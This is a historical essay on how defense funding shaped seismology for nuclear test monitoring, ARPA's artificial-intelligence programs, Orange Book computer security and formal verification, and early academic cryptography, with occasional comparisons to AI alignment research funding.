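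Later measurements put the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion at the Nevada site at about 3.9, halfway between the two estimates. At the main Soviet site it was about 4.45, higher than even the Soviet scientists had claimed. (Magnitude scales varied, so the comparison is rough.) In 1959 a US Air Force seismologist, Carl Romney, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton test, but by the early 1970s the figure was about zero.

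### Vela Uniform and its seismographs

In March 1959 a White House panel recommended large-scale funding for basic seismology. The government had been spending about $0.7 million a year, and the panel outlined budgets of about $18 million. ARPA took on the work that September as part of Project Vela, and the seismic program became known as Vela Uniform. Barth puts the increase in government funding at more than thirtyfold. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) counts $202 million for seismology before 1970, including some very expensive instrument arrays. The annual budget then fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, and universities typically received about $6 million a year.

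The most useful purchase was the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, which the US Coast and Geodetic Survey, a civilian agency, built in the early 1960s. Until then, seismographs differed from place to place, many were poorly calibrated, and institutions seldom shared their paper records. The network's stations all had identical instruments, which recorded continuously on photographic paper in a standard format. A seismologist could therefore compare the size and shape of waves from the same earthquake, recorded in Italy and Australia, without wondering whether the equipment caused any differences. By 1971 the network had 115 stations in 61 countries and territories, according to the USGS's *A decade of international cooperation brings a standard seismic point of view* (1971). Few if any of the stations were in communist countries.

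The records went to geophysicists generally. The way the program worked suggests two likely reasons for this openness. Most stations were on foreign soil, and their hosts had more reason to look after the instruments if they could use the results. The network also mainly recorded earthquakes, which were no secret. The Pentagon was less open with research that bore directly on its own tests. A 1971 comparison of explosions and earthquakes in Nevada, for example, remained unreleased for several years.

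That comparison concerned the method that finally worked, which used surface waves to tell explosions from earthquakes. Both send waves through the Earth's interior and along its surface, but explosions produce much weaker surface waves. For interior waves of the same strength, the Nevada earthquakes produced surface waves more than six times as large, on average, as those from explosions. *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* explains that the network's designers had adjusted its instruments to pick up weak surface waves. Seismologists could identify about 90 percent of sizable events as earthquakes because they were too deep or too far out at sea to be explosions, and could use surface waves to classify the rest.

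The same records also helped establish plate tectonics. Because the instruments were uniform, researchers could work out the direction of the forces in deep earthquakes around the world. According to the National Academies, the pattern under island arcs, the chains of volcanic islands beside deep trenches, fitted a slab of the Earth's outer shell sinking under its own weight. Seismologists did not have to disguise their interest in tectonics, because recognizing a bomb requires understanding ordinary earthquakes first.

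Vela did redirect some of the research, and treaty terms helped determine which seismic waves researchers studied. After 1963 the Soviet Union allowed no foreign stations on its territory, so American seismologists concentrated on waves that had traveled more than 2,000 kilometers. When negotiators returned to a comprehensive ban in the 1990s, with stations inside each country, researchers had to go back to the stronger waves found closer to a test.

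The research came too late for the treaty that had prompted it. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground testing legal, partly because American officials doubted that they could detect it. By the late 1960s seismologists had the detection ability the United States had wanted in 1963, but political resistance continued. A comprehensive treaty was not ready until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. Lynn Sykes, a Columbia seismologist, recalled in the university's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts* that opposition to the case for seismic monitoring was particularly common inside DARPA, which had paid for much of the research.

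### Why the outcomes differed

The Navy and ARPA both had narrow practical questions, but answering ARPA's happened to require a much larger share of seismology than the Navy's did of oceanography. A monitor who ignored some class of earthquake might mistake it for a bomb, while submarine commanders didn't need to know about animals such as squid, or usually about the climate, to fight effectively.

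The Navy also gained more from secrecy than ARPA did. A detailed map of the seafloor is worth more to a navy if its rival doesn't have one. Sharing an earthquake record takes away little of its military value and makes it more useful as evidence against a government that denies having tested a bomb. Lamont shows how much the type of data mattered, because its scientists worked with classified seafloor measurements and also did much of the early research on surface waves from explosions.

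Negotiations between rivals created the demand for Vela. Evidence that only one side can examine is of little use in enforcing an agreement, which is also true of AI agreements, but sharing data did not produce agreement in 1959. Military intelligence needs probably kept the program funded when the prospect of a comprehensive ban had faded. Richards and Zavales note that the greatest improvements came after 1963, while the United States was watching Soviet weapons tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had made their support for the limited treaty conditional on better monitoring and an extensive program of American underground tests.

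The contrast may also be slightly overstated because of who wrote the histories. Oreskes looked for what oceanographers had neglected, while Richards and Zavales, who acknowledge more than two decades of support from ARPA and the Air Force, explained what seismologists had achieved. A historian who searched as hard for abandoned questions in seismology might well find some.

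## ARPA and artificial intelligence, 1962–1993

In 1962 ARPA opened the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) to fund research on computing, a much broader subject than the one definite question Vela's seismologists had to answer. Over three decades IPTO and its successors changed American research on artificial intelligence twice, first by giving a few laboratories generous funding with hardly any conditions, and later by demanding military applications on a schedule.

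### Generous money, few conditions

AI research began before ARPA took an interest in it. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that brought the field's founders together, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Bell Laboratories and IBM lent the founders credibility. The Air Force, through the RAND Corporation, paid for nearly all the work on Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and a RAND programmer that proved theorems in logic. These efforts were small. IBM's interest soon declined, and an internal IBM report around 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI, so industry probably would not have built up the field in the 1960s.

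IPTO's first director, J. C. R. Licklider, was a psychologist who had worked on air defense at MIT and wanted people and computers to solve problems together. Such collaboration required time-sharing, which lets many people use one large computer at once and get quick answers. Eight of the first nine organizations the office funded in 1963 had some connection with time-sharing (Kita, 2003, *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*). ARPA's representative thus had a strong agenda of his own, but it was that of a computer researcher.

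*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives the fullest account of how the office worked. A director and a few program managers could approve a proposal in weeks, sometimes days. They came from the community they funded and usually went back to it. Licklider apparently reviewed MIT's proposal for Project MAC without outside advice, and later returned to MIT to run the project. Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. Most of the office's money went to a handful of institutions, including MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Newell, of Carnegie Mellon, recalled that once a grant arrived, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with".

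The office's money was well spent. Its support made time-sharing a normal way to use computers and paid for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which linked its first four sites in 1969. IPTO's managers wanted the network so that researchers could share scarce computers, though users turned out to want email. The armed services became interested only after the network worked. AI research took longer to produce results, but the Stanford Research Institute's work on a mobile robot called Shakey produced lasting methods for planning and machine vision, and the universities IPTO favored trained a generation of researchers.

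Roland and Shiman worry that ARPA's concentrated funding deprived other universities of money and let a few laboratories decide which ideas deserved attention. They also report that computer scientists outside ARPA's circle generally thought its agenda reasonable. This is only partly reassuring, because it probably leaves out researchers who had left the field after their approaches failed for lack of money.

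### What the Mansfield Amendment did

Historians often date the turn toward military relevance from the Mansfield Amendment, section 203 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 91-121* (1969). The amendment applied only to money authorized by that act, and it required research to have a "direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Roland and Shiman describe it as a ban on basic research, but such research could continue if someone could show that relationship.

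Few projects failed the law's test. The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969) said the law could end most of Harvard's defense grants but probably wouldn't. *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (June 1970), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office, found that the three services had disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. The disqualified projects that still drew on that year's money accounted for $8.8 million, about 2 percent of the research budget. They included a 14-year Navy study of tooth decay, which the Navy dropped on the grounds that most sailors do not serve long enough to benefit.

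The Pentagon had issued no criteria for what counted as "direct and apparent", so reviewers reached very different decisions. The Navy gave its reviewers a special category for projects whose title or stated objectives failed the test but could be revised to pass. ARPA disqualified none of its projects, though the auditors thought some were questionable, including a plan to spend $9.6 million on computer tools for behavioral scientists.

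The original wording applied for less than a year. Congress passed a successor on October 7, 1970, according to the statutory notes on the legal website Justia. Congress later wrote a looser test into permanent law. That test, reproduced in Justia's *2016 US Code* (2016), requires only a "potential relationship" to a military function, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense.

The amendment's influence went beyond its text. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970) reported that the Pentagon was also using the test to stop projects funded with money left over from earlier years. Another Physics Today report said professors worried that if they declared their work militarily relevant to keep a grant, they might have to justify to militant students why they had accepted military money for research previously described as "pure".

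ARPA's director told Congress that a review in late 1967 and early 1968 had shifted projects toward defense before section 203 became law, and that the law mainly forced the agency to document each project's relevance. Lawrence Roberts, who became director of IPTO in 1969, remembered a larger effect. His office emphasized possible impact over theory in its AI submissions to Congress, which need not have changed the research. But it also changed what it funded, adding more development work so that it could defend the overall mix.

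The decisive shift came in 1975, when George Heilmeier became director of ARPA, by then renamed DARPA. He introduced a list of questions for every proposal, an early version of the one DARPA's program managers answer today. He recalled AI researchers telling him that his job was to get money to good people and ask no questions, which he thought was irresponsible. In the early 1970s, about 60 percent of IPTO's money had gone to basic research and 40 percent to applied. Under Heilmeier, those proportions roughly reversed and IPTO's total funding stagnated.

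Because the budget was flat, more applied research meant less basic research, so this was redirection. It is much harder to say how much of it the amendment caused, because the strict wording had been gone for more than four years when Heilmeier took over. The Vietnam War had also made Congress suspicious of military research in general, and a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill for Britain's research council had cast doubt on AI's achievements. The amendment probably mattered most as a warning that managers still heeded after Congress relaxed the rule.

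### A thousand spoken words

The office set a measurable target for its speech understanding program, which Roberts started in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a computer that could understand anyone speaking continuously, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. An advisory group that included Newell and Licklider recommended an easier target of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned a second five-year program.

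The main contractors were two companies and three research institutions, including Carnegie Mellon. Most speech researchers of the time tried to give the computer the kinds of knowledge a human listener has, such as grammar, the subject of the conversation and what the speaker was likely to want. James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, relied on statistics instead. Their program, Dragon, used hidden Markov models to calculate which hidden sequence of words most probably produced the recorded sounds. It used estimates of how often one word follows another in place of rules of English.

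Dragon was the predecessor of Harpy, the Carnegie Mellon system that came closest to the target in the final demonstrations. According to the National Research Council, Harpy may have exceeded the target. But nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start, and some researchers and DARPA managers concluded that the program had failed. The details mattered because vocabulary size is a poor measure of difficulty. Recognizing one of a thousand words is fairly easy if the permitted sentences allow only a few words at each point, and hard if almost any word can come next.

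DARPA ended the program without funding the second one. Licklider later said that the program had met its main objectives but had not produced a device impressive enough to save it. If so, the researchers failed to meet a standard that had not been written down. Whether alignment research has achieved goals such as "honest" or "controllable" behavior is at least as open to dispute.

When DARPA returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984, it agreed on the tests with researchers in advance and held evaluations every year. Companies and universities from several countries joined in, including some without DARPA contracts. Good methods spread quickly because everyone could see which systems had won. The National Research Council adds that the evaluations may have narrowed the range of approaches, since a new idea that needs several years to catch up does badly in its first annual test.

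### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

The speech revival was part of the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which DARPA spent $1.0 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman to write the program's history, but stopped funding them before they finished and never gave them complete access to its records. They found that the program had two incompatible plans from the beginning.

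Robert Kahn, IPTO's director, wanted to rebuild the basic research that had shrunk under Heilmeier. He expected better chips to make better computers possible, and better computers to make AI possible, with uses that no one could specify in advance. Robert Cooper, who ran DARPA, thought Congress would never pay for that. Japan had just announced a large program to build intelligent computers, and the Reagan administration was increasing military spending, so the timing favored a proposal that included weapons. Cooper insisted on timelines and on three military applications, which were supposed to drive the research.

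All three depended on expert systems, programs that apply many if-then rules collected from human specialists.

| Application | What DARPA planned in 1983 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle (Army) | Scout 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h and report back | Averaged 14 km/h in a 1987 demonstration; canceled in 1988 |
| Pilot's associate (Air Force) | Help a pilot with flight systems, navigation and tactics in real time | Produced some useful components; canceled before completion |
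| Battle management (Navy) | Estimate the strength of both sides, propose strikes and simulate the results | Produced two planning and analysis systems for the Navy |

The land vehicle is the best-documented case of a deadline changing research methods. Martin Marietta, the contractor, had to show progress in public demonstrations, the first in May 1985. The vehicle steered by finding the edges of the road in camera images. Shadows, dirt on the pavement and the low autumn sun interfered with this method, and its performance varied from month to month. Martin's engineers increasingly worked on whatever the next demonstration required. One of their programs treated the road as perfectly flat, which made it fast but inaccurate. They ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration.

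DARPA had also meant the vehicle to be a shared test bed for university researchers, but Martin had little time to try risky software that might not help with the next demonstration. Some researchers feared becoming mere subcontractors. Carnegie Mellon persuaded DARPA to pay for a cheaper vehicle, Navlab, which moved slowly at first but could be used for experiments that might fail. In November 1987, the day after the land vehicle had performed well in a demonstration, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon told a DARPA review that the program was "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and canceled the vehicle the following April. The Army, its intended user, had never shown much interest.

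The program as a whole did not simply replace basic research with applications. The National Research Council compiled figures that allow a comparison of the two.

| US federal funding for AI research | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $44 million | $86 million |
| Applied, including Strategic Computing | $62 million | $188 million |
| Basic research as a share of the total | 42% | 31% |

Unlike in the Heilmeier years, the budget for basic research nearly doubled even as its share of funding fell. Much of the increase came from civilian agencies, though DARPA's spending on basic AI research also rose, from $22 million to $36 million. These budget labels are somewhat arbitrary, and the land vehicle shows that the conditions attached to funding could matter more than its label.

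By 1993, speech recognition and language understanding had met or exceeded the goals set in 1983, while computer vision and expert systems had disappointed. DART, a logistics program, helped plan the movement of troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War, and a former ARPA director reportedly said that it justified all of the agency's investment in AI. DART was clearly useful, but officials have an obvious interest in valuing their agency's work highly.

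Support fell for several reasons. Kahn and Cooper both left in 1985, and no one afterward reconciled the two plans. Deficit-reduction cuts in 1986 hit the program hard because President Reagan had shielded missile defense from them. Expert systems proved brittle, and a small change in knowledge or practice could make one useless. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, doubted that anyone could orchestrate a technology as complex as machine intelligence, and he withdrew money from struggling areas. DARPA moved toward fast parallel computers for scientific problems such as weather prediction, where progress was better. It let the program expire in June 1993 without a public review of what the billion dollars had bought.

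### Who set the agenda?

The historian Paul Edwards argued in *The Closed World* (1996) that military needs shaped the concepts of computing and AI as well as their budgets. In his view, problems such as air defense encouraged researchers to imagine a world that a computer could monitor and control, and to think of minds as parts of the same kind of system. In a history of IPTO published the same year, Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill described an office that hired researchers as managers and let them and their colleagues set much of the agenda.

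There is good evidence for both views. Newell's recollections, the short list of objectives for Project MAC, and the range of topics that Licklider funded, from theorem proving to computer graphics, support Norberg and O'Neill. But Licklider had formed his ideas partly through air-defense work, and he defended AI as a key to better command and control. Norberg's own summary of the book, written for the Computing Research Association, also links the choice of programs to bottlenecks in command and control. Both views can be right, because a patron can leave researchers alone when they already see its problems as their own.

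Edwards's claim is harder to test, because AI's central ideas came from several places. Claude Shannon's papers on computer chess came out of Bell Laboratories. Newell stressed that his work with Simon reflected the agenda of Carnegie's business school, which was to understand how people make decisions. The school had money from the Ford Foundation as well as from the Navy and Air Force. Military money may have favored some of these ideas over others, but AI would probably have had them without it. The evidence that the military influenced which problems researchers chose and what methods they used is much stronger for the years after 1975, when researchers openly fought with DARPA's managers over both and often lost.

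Approaches that mostly did without ARPA's money offer another way to judge its influence. The clearest success among them is statistical speech recognition, which was outside the mainstream of AI but still depended partly on defense patronage. The Bakers started out in DARPA's speech program, and the mathematics owed a good deal to researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which works for the Pentagon. When the program ended, IBM continued the research, and the Bakers worked there before founding their own company in 1982. By the late 1990s, their product was the leading speech-recognition program on the market.

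Personal computers owed less to DARPA. Most of DARPA's computing community looked down on them when they appeared in the late 1970s, but competing manufacturers eventually paid for far more research than the Strategic Computing Initiative did. Cheaper workstations also ruined the market for the specialized AI computers that the program had encouraged companies to build.

Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules people write, had a harder time. Roland and Shiman cite the view that a critical 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert nearly stopped American research on them. Both worked at MIT, one of ARPA's favored centers, which gave their opinion unusual weight. Strategic Computing's managers also discounted neural networks, although by the early 1990s Carnegie Mellon was using them to steer a successor to Navlab. Today's leading AI models are neural networks.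 More ARPA money in the 1970s would probably have kept more people working on them, but the computers of the time were far too slow to run anything like today's systems, so funding can explain only part of the delay.

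## Computer security and program verification, 1967–1999

Time-sharing, which ARPA did much to spread, put several people's programs and data into one computer's memory at the same time. Universities could accept the risk that one user might read another's files, but the armed services could not, because some files were secret and some users had no clearance. They wanted more than a manufacturer's assurance that uncleared users couldn't reach secret files, so they paid for mathematical proof. This case resembles alignment more closely than the earlier ones because the patron wanted evidence that a complicated system would behave as intended even if somebody had tampered with part of it.

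### Different clearances, one computer

*Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the military's concern with computer security to a 1967 speech by Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA). Some systems at the time could stop one program from overwriting another's data but not from reading it. Peters argued that a secure operating system had to treat every program as hostile and prevent both, and guessed that this would add no more than about 10 percent to its cost.

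Until such systems existed, the services had to keep separate computers or clear every user for the most secret file on a shared one. In 1972 an Air Force panel put the waste at $100 million a year. It also reported that "tiger teams", friendly experts who tried to break into existing systems, had succeeded every time. Manufacturers patched the holes and the teams found others. Roger Schell, the Air Force major who had commissioned the panel, concluded that testing could never settle the matter, because a system that survived might simply have faced an unimaginative team. (The same objection applies to red teams that probe AI models for dangerous behavior.)

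Schell proposed a security kernel, a small program that checks every request for data. If the kernel is correct, the rest of the operating system can be full of mistakes without leaking secrets. MITRE built a demonstration kernel of about 1,000 instructions, which seemed short enough to prove secure, but a proof first required a precise definition of "secure".

### No reading up, no writing down

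David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE supplied the standard definition, with Air Force money, between 1972 and 1976. Every file has a classification, from unclassified through confidential and secret to top secret, and every running program has a level that depends on its user's clearance. Two rules govern access:

- A program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's classification (no reading up).
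- A program that can read one file may write to another only if the second file's classification is at least as high as the first's (no writing down).

Suppose Ruth has a secret clearance and Carl has none. They share a computer that holds a secret convoy plan and an unclassified lunch menu.

| | Convoy plan (secret) | Lunch menu (unclassified) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, working at the secret level | Read and write | Read only |
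| Carl | Write only | Read and write |

The first rule, familiar from paper documents, keeps Carl from reading the plan. The second guards against programs more than people, which is why it stops even a trusted officer from correcting a lunch menu. Carl might write a handy text editor with a hidden routine, a Trojan horse, and persuade Ruth to use it. Running at Ruth's level, the editor could read the convoy plan and copy it into the menu for Carl to find. The second rule blocks the copy without anyone having to inspect the editor. Ruth can still correct the menu by opening a separate session at the unclassified level, where no program can read the plan.

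Carl's "write only" access to the plan is stranger still, because he could add a false departure time to a document he isn't allowed to see. This breaks neither rule, since no secret has leaked.

Bell and LaPadula also proved that a system remains secure if it starts in a secure state and every change it permits leaves the rules satisfied. They called this the Basic Security Theorem. The proof works by induction, so designers need to check each kind of step but not every possible sequence of steps.

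Real systems needed exceptions. A program that manages a shared printer has to read top-secret files and write to the queue for unclassified ones, so designers had to exempt it from the second rule and show separately that it was trustworthy. Information could also leak through covert channels, which the rules did not cover. For example, many systems refuse to let one user change a file while another is reading it. A Trojan horse in Ruth's session could open the menu to signal a one and close it to signal a zero, and Carl could receive the convoy plan bit by bit by repeatedly trying to edit the menu. Developers could slow these channels but could not remove them all without badly degrading the system.

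In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory raised a deeper objection with an imaginary computer called System Z. Whenever anyone asks System Z for anything, it lowers every user and every file to the lowest security level. Everyone can then read everything, yet McLean claimed the theorem still held. The rules restricted access according to the current labels but did not restrict changes to the labels. Specialists disagreed about whether this refuted the model or only showed that it needed another condition.

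### The Orange Book and class A1

For most of the 1970s the government paid contractors to build secure systems. Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official who had managed ARPA's security research, wanted commercial manufacturers to build them and a government center to grade the results. He proposed putting the center in a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards. The NSA's director pounded on a desk and promised to go to the president to stop the plan. The center opened inside the NSA in 1981, at first with a good deal of independence.

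In August 1983 the US Department of Defense published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner 2015) lists its seven classes, from D through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. In the C classes, users decide who may see their files. From B1 upward, the system also restricts every user's access according to the labels on files and the user's clearance. Class A1 mainly added a requirement for formal proof that the system's design met its security policy.

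To reach A1, a manufacturer had to write the security policy and a specification of each kernel operation in a formal language. Mathematicians used software approved by the center to prove that the specification obeyed the policy. They also had to look for covert channels and show, less formally, that the program matched the specification.

The proof therefore covered the design but not the code. The center had planned a higher class, A2, that would have covered both, but the tools were not ready. Fewer than 200 people had the skills to verify code, and in one early project, highly trained specialists verified perhaps two to six lines per working day. At that rate, one specialist would have needed 7 to 20 years to verify the kernel of Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, which had about 10,000 lines.

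Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built a leading automated prover, called proofs about designs alone a "travesty of mathematical proof" because the running program might not match its design. Peter Neumann, who worked on secure systems at the research institute SRI, replied that proofs about code are worthless if the specification is wrong. He wanted to use proof attempts to find flaws, and expected the most important ones to be in the design. Neumann's argument seems the better one for a research program, though a buyer could easily have taken "verified" to mean more than that the design had been searched for flaws.

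### How a definition chose the theorems

The center defined security as confidentiality, so manufacturers who wanted a high grade had to prove theorems about confidentiality. The clearest evidence comes from LOCK, a secure operating system that the NSA's center funded from 1987. Smith explains in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (2001) that LOCK's mathematicians modeled the separation of classified information because the Orange Book centered on it. Nobody required them to model whether the system would stay running or respond quickly, so their proofs could not reveal flaws in either.

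The same concern guided more ambitious mathematics. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of SRI defined noninterference, under which one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. This definition covers covert channels, which Bell and LaPadula had to treat separately, but it still concerns who can learn what. Richard Feiertag, also at SRI, built an influential tool that traced how information flowed between variables in a specification.

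The center approved three sets of proof tools, but approval had drawbacks. Developers had to convert the tools to run on Multics, the center's time-sharing system, just as other users were moving to stand-alone machines. Approved tools also came under export controls, which classed theorem-proving programs as auxiliary military equipment. Walker complained that the NSA was stifling technologies it should have promoted. The agency also delayed openness in this field, though less than in cryptography, where it was contesting what academics could publish. Clark Weissman presented a paper on Blacker, a secure military network system, at a 1988 conference but could not publish it until 1992.

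David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney made the best-known objection to the definition in 1987. A business, they argued, usually has more to fear from someone who alters its records than from someone who reads them. It needs integrity, meaning that nobody can change data improperly, and that includes employees with every right to use the system. They drew their two main conditions from bookkeeping:

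- Users may change protected data only through approved programs, each of which turns valid records into valid records. A payment program, for example, reduces the company's cash and its debt to the supplier by the same amount.
- No one person may carry out every step of a sensitive transaction. One employee orders the goods, another confirms their arrival and a third pays the bill.

To enforce these conditions, the system must identify its users and control which programs each may run on which data. It must log every change in enough detail for an auditor to reconstruct it, and check outside data before admitting it to the protected records. Whoever certifies a program may not run it. The Bell–LaPadula rules let Carl add the false departure time. They also cannot express a permission such as "Ruth may change the ledger, but only with the payment program", because they compare levels without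 regard to what a program does to the data.

The patron had given integrity some attention. The Air Force had paid for work on an integrity model at MITRE in the 1970s. The NSA's center co-sponsored a workshop in October 1987 in response to Clark and Wilson, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. LOCK included a mechanism that covered some of Clark and Wilson's conditions. But integrity never became as prominent as confidentiality, on which the top grades continued to depend.

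It is fairly safe to say that the military redirected researchers' choice of problems, though within limits. Academics had taken up program verification by the early 1970s because so much software was unreliable, so the military did not create the field, but it did influence which properties they tried to verify. It also had little competition. In a 1981 survey, Landwehr explained that the existing models concerned military security because the need had been more apparent there. Without the Pentagon, researchers might have proved fewer theorems about security of any kind and put more effort into showing that programs computed the right answer.

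Europe offers a loose comparison. European officials assessed a system's security functions separately from the strength of the evidence for them, so a simple system could earn a high grade for proof. By the mid-1990s, MacKenzie and Pottinger report, safety-critical systems such as aircraft controls, where Europe was more important, were replacing security as the leading application of verification. Different customers apparently wanted different theorems proved, though European defense ministries were also among the customers.

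### What A1 cost, and who bought it

Few A1 projects did well.

| System | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SCOMP | Honeywell | Reached A1 in 1985, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even |
| VAX security kernel | Digital Equipment | Begun in 1981, tested by outside users from late 1989, canceled in 1990 |
| Blacker | System Development Corporation | Begun in 1984, reached A1 in 1991 after five years of evaluation |
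| LOCK | Honeywell, then Secure Computing | Cost about $23 million from 1987 to 1992, never completed an A1 evaluation |

Digital's kernel was the most prominent failure. Its developers kept their development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, cut off from the company's network. They were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating, and the outside tests went well. But it ran on aging hardware, did not support Ethernet, and was a time-sharing system when customers were buying workstations. Export controls would probably have blocked many sales, even to close NATO allies. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, decided that canceling the kernel made more business sense than selling it at a loss.

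The government was partly to blame for the weak demand. A Honeywell employee who had worked on SCOMP said that the government's requests for bids called for strong security, but officials then waived or weakened the requirement. Evaluation took years, so secure products reached the market late and cost more than ordinary ones, which discouraged buyers and raised the price further. When Honeywell considered a new version of SCOMP, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent over a B3 rating, and the company stopped doing proofs.

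Banks, the obvious civilian customers, had no use for secret and top-secret labels. Lipner's figures for 1984 to 1998 add up to 76 completed evaluations. Sixty were at C2 or B1, and only four were at A1. Some were repeat evaluations of the same product.

LOCK provides the best figures on the costs and benefits of the proofs. Formal work added about 58 percent to the cost of the security-critical software, far more than the 10 percent Peters had predicted for a secure operating system. It uncovered 68 percent of the flaws that developers found in the mechanisms for separating classified information. That share is probably too high, because LOCK's developers did relatively little testing, and more thorough tests later revealed many flaws that the proofs had missed.

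Secure Computing then spent about $9 million turning LOCK into the Standard Mail Guard, which passes email between secret and unclassified networks. Smith reports that formal methods could have detected only 14 percent of the flaws found during the project. The guard also required an exception to the rule against sending information to a less secret level, since people on the secret network needed to send messages out after checking them. The first proofs showed that the guard protected secrets except where trusted software bypassed the rules, but customers were buying the guard for what that software did. The team later wrote a policy that covered it. Alignment researchers could repeat this mistake if a funder asks them for evidence of assurance, as the 2026 AI Forge program does, and they prove the property that is easiest to state.

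Lipner judges the Orange Book harshly. He credits it with getting manufacturers to take security more seriously and leading to international cooperation on evaluation, but says it also sent researchers into "blind alleys", including formal models of mandatory security that hardly any customer used. Lipner had reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later canceled Digital's kernel, so he had seen it both as a reviewer and from inside a manufacturer, but he also had an interest in justifying the cancellation.

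Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, are more favorable to the older approach. MIT and its industrial partners had developed Multics with ARPA money and with security in mind, and the Air Force had helped to strengthen it. Karger and Schell argue that it was more secure than the systems on sale in 2002. This is compatible with Lipner's account, since a very secure product can still find no buyers. Lipner also notes that by the late 1990s evaluated products resisted attackers no better than others did. This is strong evidence against the lower grades, but there were too few A1 systems to conclude much about that grade.

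Events outside the Pentagon's control also hurt the program. The Orange Book's classes covered stand-alone computers, as Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, and by 1990 most of the hard problems involved networks. The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book in 1999.

### A helicopter that the hackers could not take over

The best argument for the patronage is that it supported proof when almost nobody would buy it. Security agencies paid for much of the development of the three approved tool sets and early work at SRI that relied on Boyer and Moore's prover. They also trained people. At the System Development Corporation, early teams threw specifications "over the wall" to programmers who treated them as code and could not understand them. By the time of Blacker, the company taught its programmers the notation and had its mathematicians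 check the code, which uncovered problems early.

Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* says that formal methods then spent decades in the shadows, with a reputation for taking far too long and requiring a doctorate. DARPA helped revive them in the 2010s through its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, whose first manager was the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher. In the program's best-known test, a red team of hackers started with access to part of the onboard computer system of Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter, and tried to reach the flight controls. They failed, according to a magazine account reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, despite having six weeks and more access than a real attacker could expect. Fisher said they could not "disrupt the operation in any way".

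Schell's warning about unimaginative tiger teams also applies to this test, but here the developers had a proof as well as a failed attack. The helicopter used the seL4 kernel. In 2009, researchers at NICTA, an Australian laboratory funded mainly with civilian government money, had proved that the kernel's code was correct, as well as its design. The code proof that the Orange Book's planners had postponed therefore came largely from outside American defense patronage, and DARPA's contribution was to show that it could protect a real vehicle.

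HACMS also had a goal closer to what its user needed. An outsider who seizes a helicopter's controls threatens its integrity, which matters at least as much to an air force as to a bank. DARPA has since tried to reduce the work such proofs require. PROVERS, one of its later programs, aims to make formal methods usable by ordinary engineers, according to the U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*.

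## Academic cryptographers and the National Security Agency, 1975–1997

Unlike the researchers who tried to prove computers secure, the academics who took up cryptography in the 1970s did not depend heavily on the NSA, the agency behind the Orange Book. Several of the most important had grants from the civilian National Science Foundation (NSF), and businesses were starting to need what they invented. The NSA's job was to read foreign governments' messages and protect American ones, and it had long had the subject almost to itself. It tried to limit what the academics published and mostly failed, though it had more success with the government's standard cipher.

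### Public keys and a warning letter

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of a public key. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) compares the system to a mailbox with two combinations. The owner gives everyone the combination for putting messages in and keeps the one for taking them out.

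Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT soon found a practical version, RSA, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Suppose the recipient picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the message 4, a sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily work out the secret exponent, 7. It is easy to factor 33, but real keys use primes so large that no known method could factor their product in a reasonable time.

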